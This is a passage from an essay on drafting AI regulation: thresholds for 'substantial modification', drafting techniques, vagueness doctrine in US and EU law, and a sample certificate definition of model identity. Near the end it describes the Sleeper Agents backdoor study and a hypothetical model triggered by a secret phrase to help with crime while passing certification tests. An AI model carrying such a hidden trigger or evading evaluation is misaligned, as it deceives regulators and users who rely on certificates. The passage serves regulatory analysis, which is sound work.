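Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can work out cheaply in advance how it applies to them. A developer will probably check how the law applies to an update if doing so costs €2,000, but may guess if it costs €50,000.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) focuses on the errors that rules cause. A restaurant owner who wants to prevent disturbances puts up a sign reading "No dogs allowed". The rule is over-inclusive, because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, because it admits a noisy parrot. The Commission's one-third guideline has both faults if officials treat it as a strict rule for identifying important changes. It would exclude the change from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 but cover a firm that used half of M's compute to add recent news and changed little else.

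Kaplow separates such errors from the choice between rules and standards, because they often result from simplicity and a rule can be complex. The restaurant could list twenty animals and three exceptions. A regulator could likewise combine compute with tests of virology, hacking and refusals, which would reduce the errors but make the rule harder to write and check.

### Staying just under a line

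People also change their behaviour in response to a sharp rule. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in a 2016 study that the number of firms drops sharply at that size, with unusually many just below it. A company that modifies M could similarly stop training at 32% of the original compute, or distil the model so that the earlier training doesn't count.

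Lawmakers can forbid deliberate avoidance, but then officials have to judge motives. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and when people began to split larger sums into smaller deposits, Congress made it a crime to do so to avoid a report. The $10,000 threshold is still precise, but whether someone who deposited $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday was avoiding a report depends on their purpose. A ban on splitting up an AI modification to stay below a one-third threshold would raise the same question. A firm that stopped at 32% because it ran out of money would have done nothing wrong, but its training records might look the same as those of a firm that stopped there to avoid the rule.

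Vague standards allow a different kind of manoeuvre, in which firms influence what regulators later require. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analyse a regulator that watches how firms behave before fixing a requirement. The regulator can infer the firms' costs from their behaviour and set a more suitable requirement, but a firm that is large relative to its market will choose its behaviour to influence the result. Only a few companies train frontier models. If all of them published short reports after major updates, officials might conclude that longer ones were too expensive. Kotowski and colleagues find that firms cannot influence fixed rules in this way, although they can still lobby while legislators write them.

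### What drafting techniques can remove

The EU's drafting guide tells drafters to be precise, "leaving no uncertainty in the mind of the reader". Drafters can get closer to this with several techniques, each of which reduces a different kind of unclarity.

| Technique | Example for AI | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeming provision | Treat a copy with a matching hash as the certified model | Vagueness in the cases it names | Wrong answers in some of those cases |
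| Rebuttable presumption | Presume high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP | Doubt caused by missing evidence | How much evidence rebuts it |
| Indicative criterion | Take a third of the original compute as a sign of significant change | Some doubt far from the number | Cases near the number, and exceptions |
| List of examples | Name a new language as minor and new tools as substantial | Vagueness in the listed cases | How similar another case must be |
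| Changes declared in advance | Allow quarterly retraining within stated limits | Doubt about planned changes | Unplanned changes |
| Delegated updating | Let an agency revise the threshold each year | Gaps that new techniques create | Cases that arise before the revision |
| Advance ruling | Let a regulator decide about M-4bit before release | Doubt about the official decision in one case | Other cases |

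Stating the intended meaning is enough to resolve ambiguity, without any of these techniques. Under a convention described in the US House of Representatives' *Guide to Legislative Drafting*, a definition that begins with "means" is complete, while one that begins with "includes" leaves room for other items. For example, "substantial modification means retraining or replacing the model" excludes a new system prompt. If "includes" replaced "means", a new system prompt could arguably count.

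A deeming provision is the most powerful technique because it settles a case whether or not the result matches ordinary usage. It works well where an error would do little harm, such as when treating every renamed but identical file as the same model.

A rebuttable presumption also produces an outcome when the evidence is poor, because the side with the burden of proof loses. It can also help in a true borderline case, where neither side can prove its claim. Suppose the law presumes that M-4bit has lost its certificate unless its maker shows that the model is "no more dangerous". A maker who can't show this needs a new certificate. But people can still dispute whether the maker has shown it, so higher-order vagueness remains, although it affects fewer cases.

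CERRE recommends that the Commission's future guidance on "substantial modification" combine general criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It would also sort changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or human supervision. Changes in supervision are easy to overlook. A hospital may make its triage system more dangerous without changing the software if it replaces the experienced nurses who check the output with untrained staff.

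CERRE points to EU guidance on software in medical devices, which uses a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. It accepts that its own proposals would still require case-by-case judgement, and warns that rigid criteria could quickly fall behind the technology. That makes it important for legislatures to delegate the power to update them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise key definitions. The final law leaves revisions to the legislature, which keeps the decision with elected politicians but means that an outdated definition stays in force until they act.

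Advance rulings are common in tax and customs law. An importer in the EU can ask a customs authority which tariff category a product belongs to, and the answer normally binds customs authorities for three years. An AI developer could ask for a similar ruling on M-4bit, which would settle the question for that release without providing a general definition. Like other forms of prior approval, though, the procedure would be too slow for a company that releases several checkpoints a day.

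### How much vagueness the law permits

Legal certainty gives lawmakers a reason to use these techniques. The essay collection *Vagueness and Law* describes legal certainty as a pillar of the rule of law, because people need to know what the law requires and judges need a basis for impartial decisions. Courts sometimes hold legislators to this ideal.

In the United States, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't understand what it forbids, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Hessick (2017) counts this as the second time in five years that the Court had used the doctrine to strike down or significantly limit a criminal statute. The Court stressed that judges had to apply this test to an imagined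 typical version of the crime, and it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to actual conduct. "Substantially modified" is closer to the phrases in those laws, because a court would apply it to an actual release.

Courts also try to avoid striking laws down, and Johnson (2024), in *Vagueness Avoidance*, explains that they can typically do so by interpreting the unclear words narrowly. A court might hold that California's phrase covers only changes that make a developer's published risk assessment misleading. In criminal cases, courts may also give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Soames points out that a court must then decide which cases are clear, and that "clear case" also has borderline cases.

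The test is less strict for business regulation. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes how the strictness varies with the kind of law, citing *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that businesses can study the law in advance and sometimes ask officials to clarify it, and that civil penalties call for less precision than criminal ones. McCarl finds that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulation even when it carries criminal penalties.

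SB 53 regulates businesses and imposes civil penalties, so a vagueness challenge to "substantially modified" would probably fail. A developer's best argument might be that the law compels speech by requiring published reports, because courts apply a stricter test where vagueness threatens free speech. Even if the challenge succeeded, the legislature would only have to write a clearer phrase, not one that settles every case.

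The EU principle of legal certainty leads to a similar result. It requires EU rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations, especially where a breach has serious consequences. In the *Rosneft* case (2017), about sanctions on Russian oil companies, the Court of Justice held that member states could impose criminal penalties for breaching the sanctions even though the Court had not yet clarified their scope. Judges may clarify terms gradually if the results are reasonably foreseeable. The AI Act's "substantial modification" is therefore unlikely to be invalid just because it has borderline cases. Legal certainty could still help a provider contest a fine based on an interpretation it could not have foreseen.

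### A sample definition for a certificate

To see how far careful drafting can go, suppose M-chat has a certificate stating that it refused 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests. The law might provide:

*For the purposes of this certificate, a model is the same model as the certified model if and only if:*

*(a) the SHA-256 hashes of its weights and listed settings match those in the certificate; or*

*(b) a listed laboratory has run every listed test on it once, and no score is more than two percentage points worse than the certified model's recorded score.*

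This definition works well for most of the M family. An exact copy of M-chat passes under (a), and every other version goes to the laboratory. A copy ruined by the loss of one weight should fail there if the list includes a test of general ability. M-4bit passes if it refuses at least 93% of the requests and does well enough on the other tests. The certified version is always the baseline, so small losses cannot build up over many updates.

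Whether two models count as the same under the definition can depend on which was certified first, so the relation is not identity. If M-chat is certified and refuses 95% of the requests, M-4bit, which refuses 98%, counts as the same as M-chat. If M-4bit had been certified first, M-chat would be three points worse and would not count as the same as M-4bit. A drafter could avoid this oddity, without losing anything, by writing "covered by the certificate" instead of "the same".

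The laboratory's score also depends partly on chance. Suppose an altered version would refuse 92.5% of such requests in the long run, just below the limit. In a test of 1,000 requests, it would still score 93% or better more than a quarter of the time. If its maker could run the test three times, the chance of passing at least once would be over 60%. The definition limits this by allowing only one run and using the recorded score. This always gives an answer that people can find, although a model slightly below the intended standard may keep its certificate.

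A hidden trigger causes more serious trouble. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Suppose someone trains M-chat to help with any crime when a request contains a secret phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. If the tests do not include the phrase, the altered model passes them, so (b) clearly classes it as the same model, and anyone who relies on the certificate is badly misled.

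The drafter could add a condition that the maker knows of "no reason to expect greater risk", similar to the one in the EU Code of Practice. This would exclude the sabotaged model if its maker had added the trigger deliberately. But it could be unclear whether a developer who retrained M-chat on chemistry textbooks had such a reason, so the condition would reintroduce vagueness. The drafter could instead delete (b) and require identical hashes, but this would exclude every harmless update as well as the sabotaged model.

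Even a definition that requires identical hashes would not settle the case of a model that adjusts its weights during each conversation. The model's file could match the certificate before a conversation and differ afterwards, and the definition does not specify when to calculate the hash. If the law requires a match only when the model starts, the certificate will still apply after a thousand conversations, however much the model has changed, but if the hash must match throughout, no model that learns in this way can keep a certificate.
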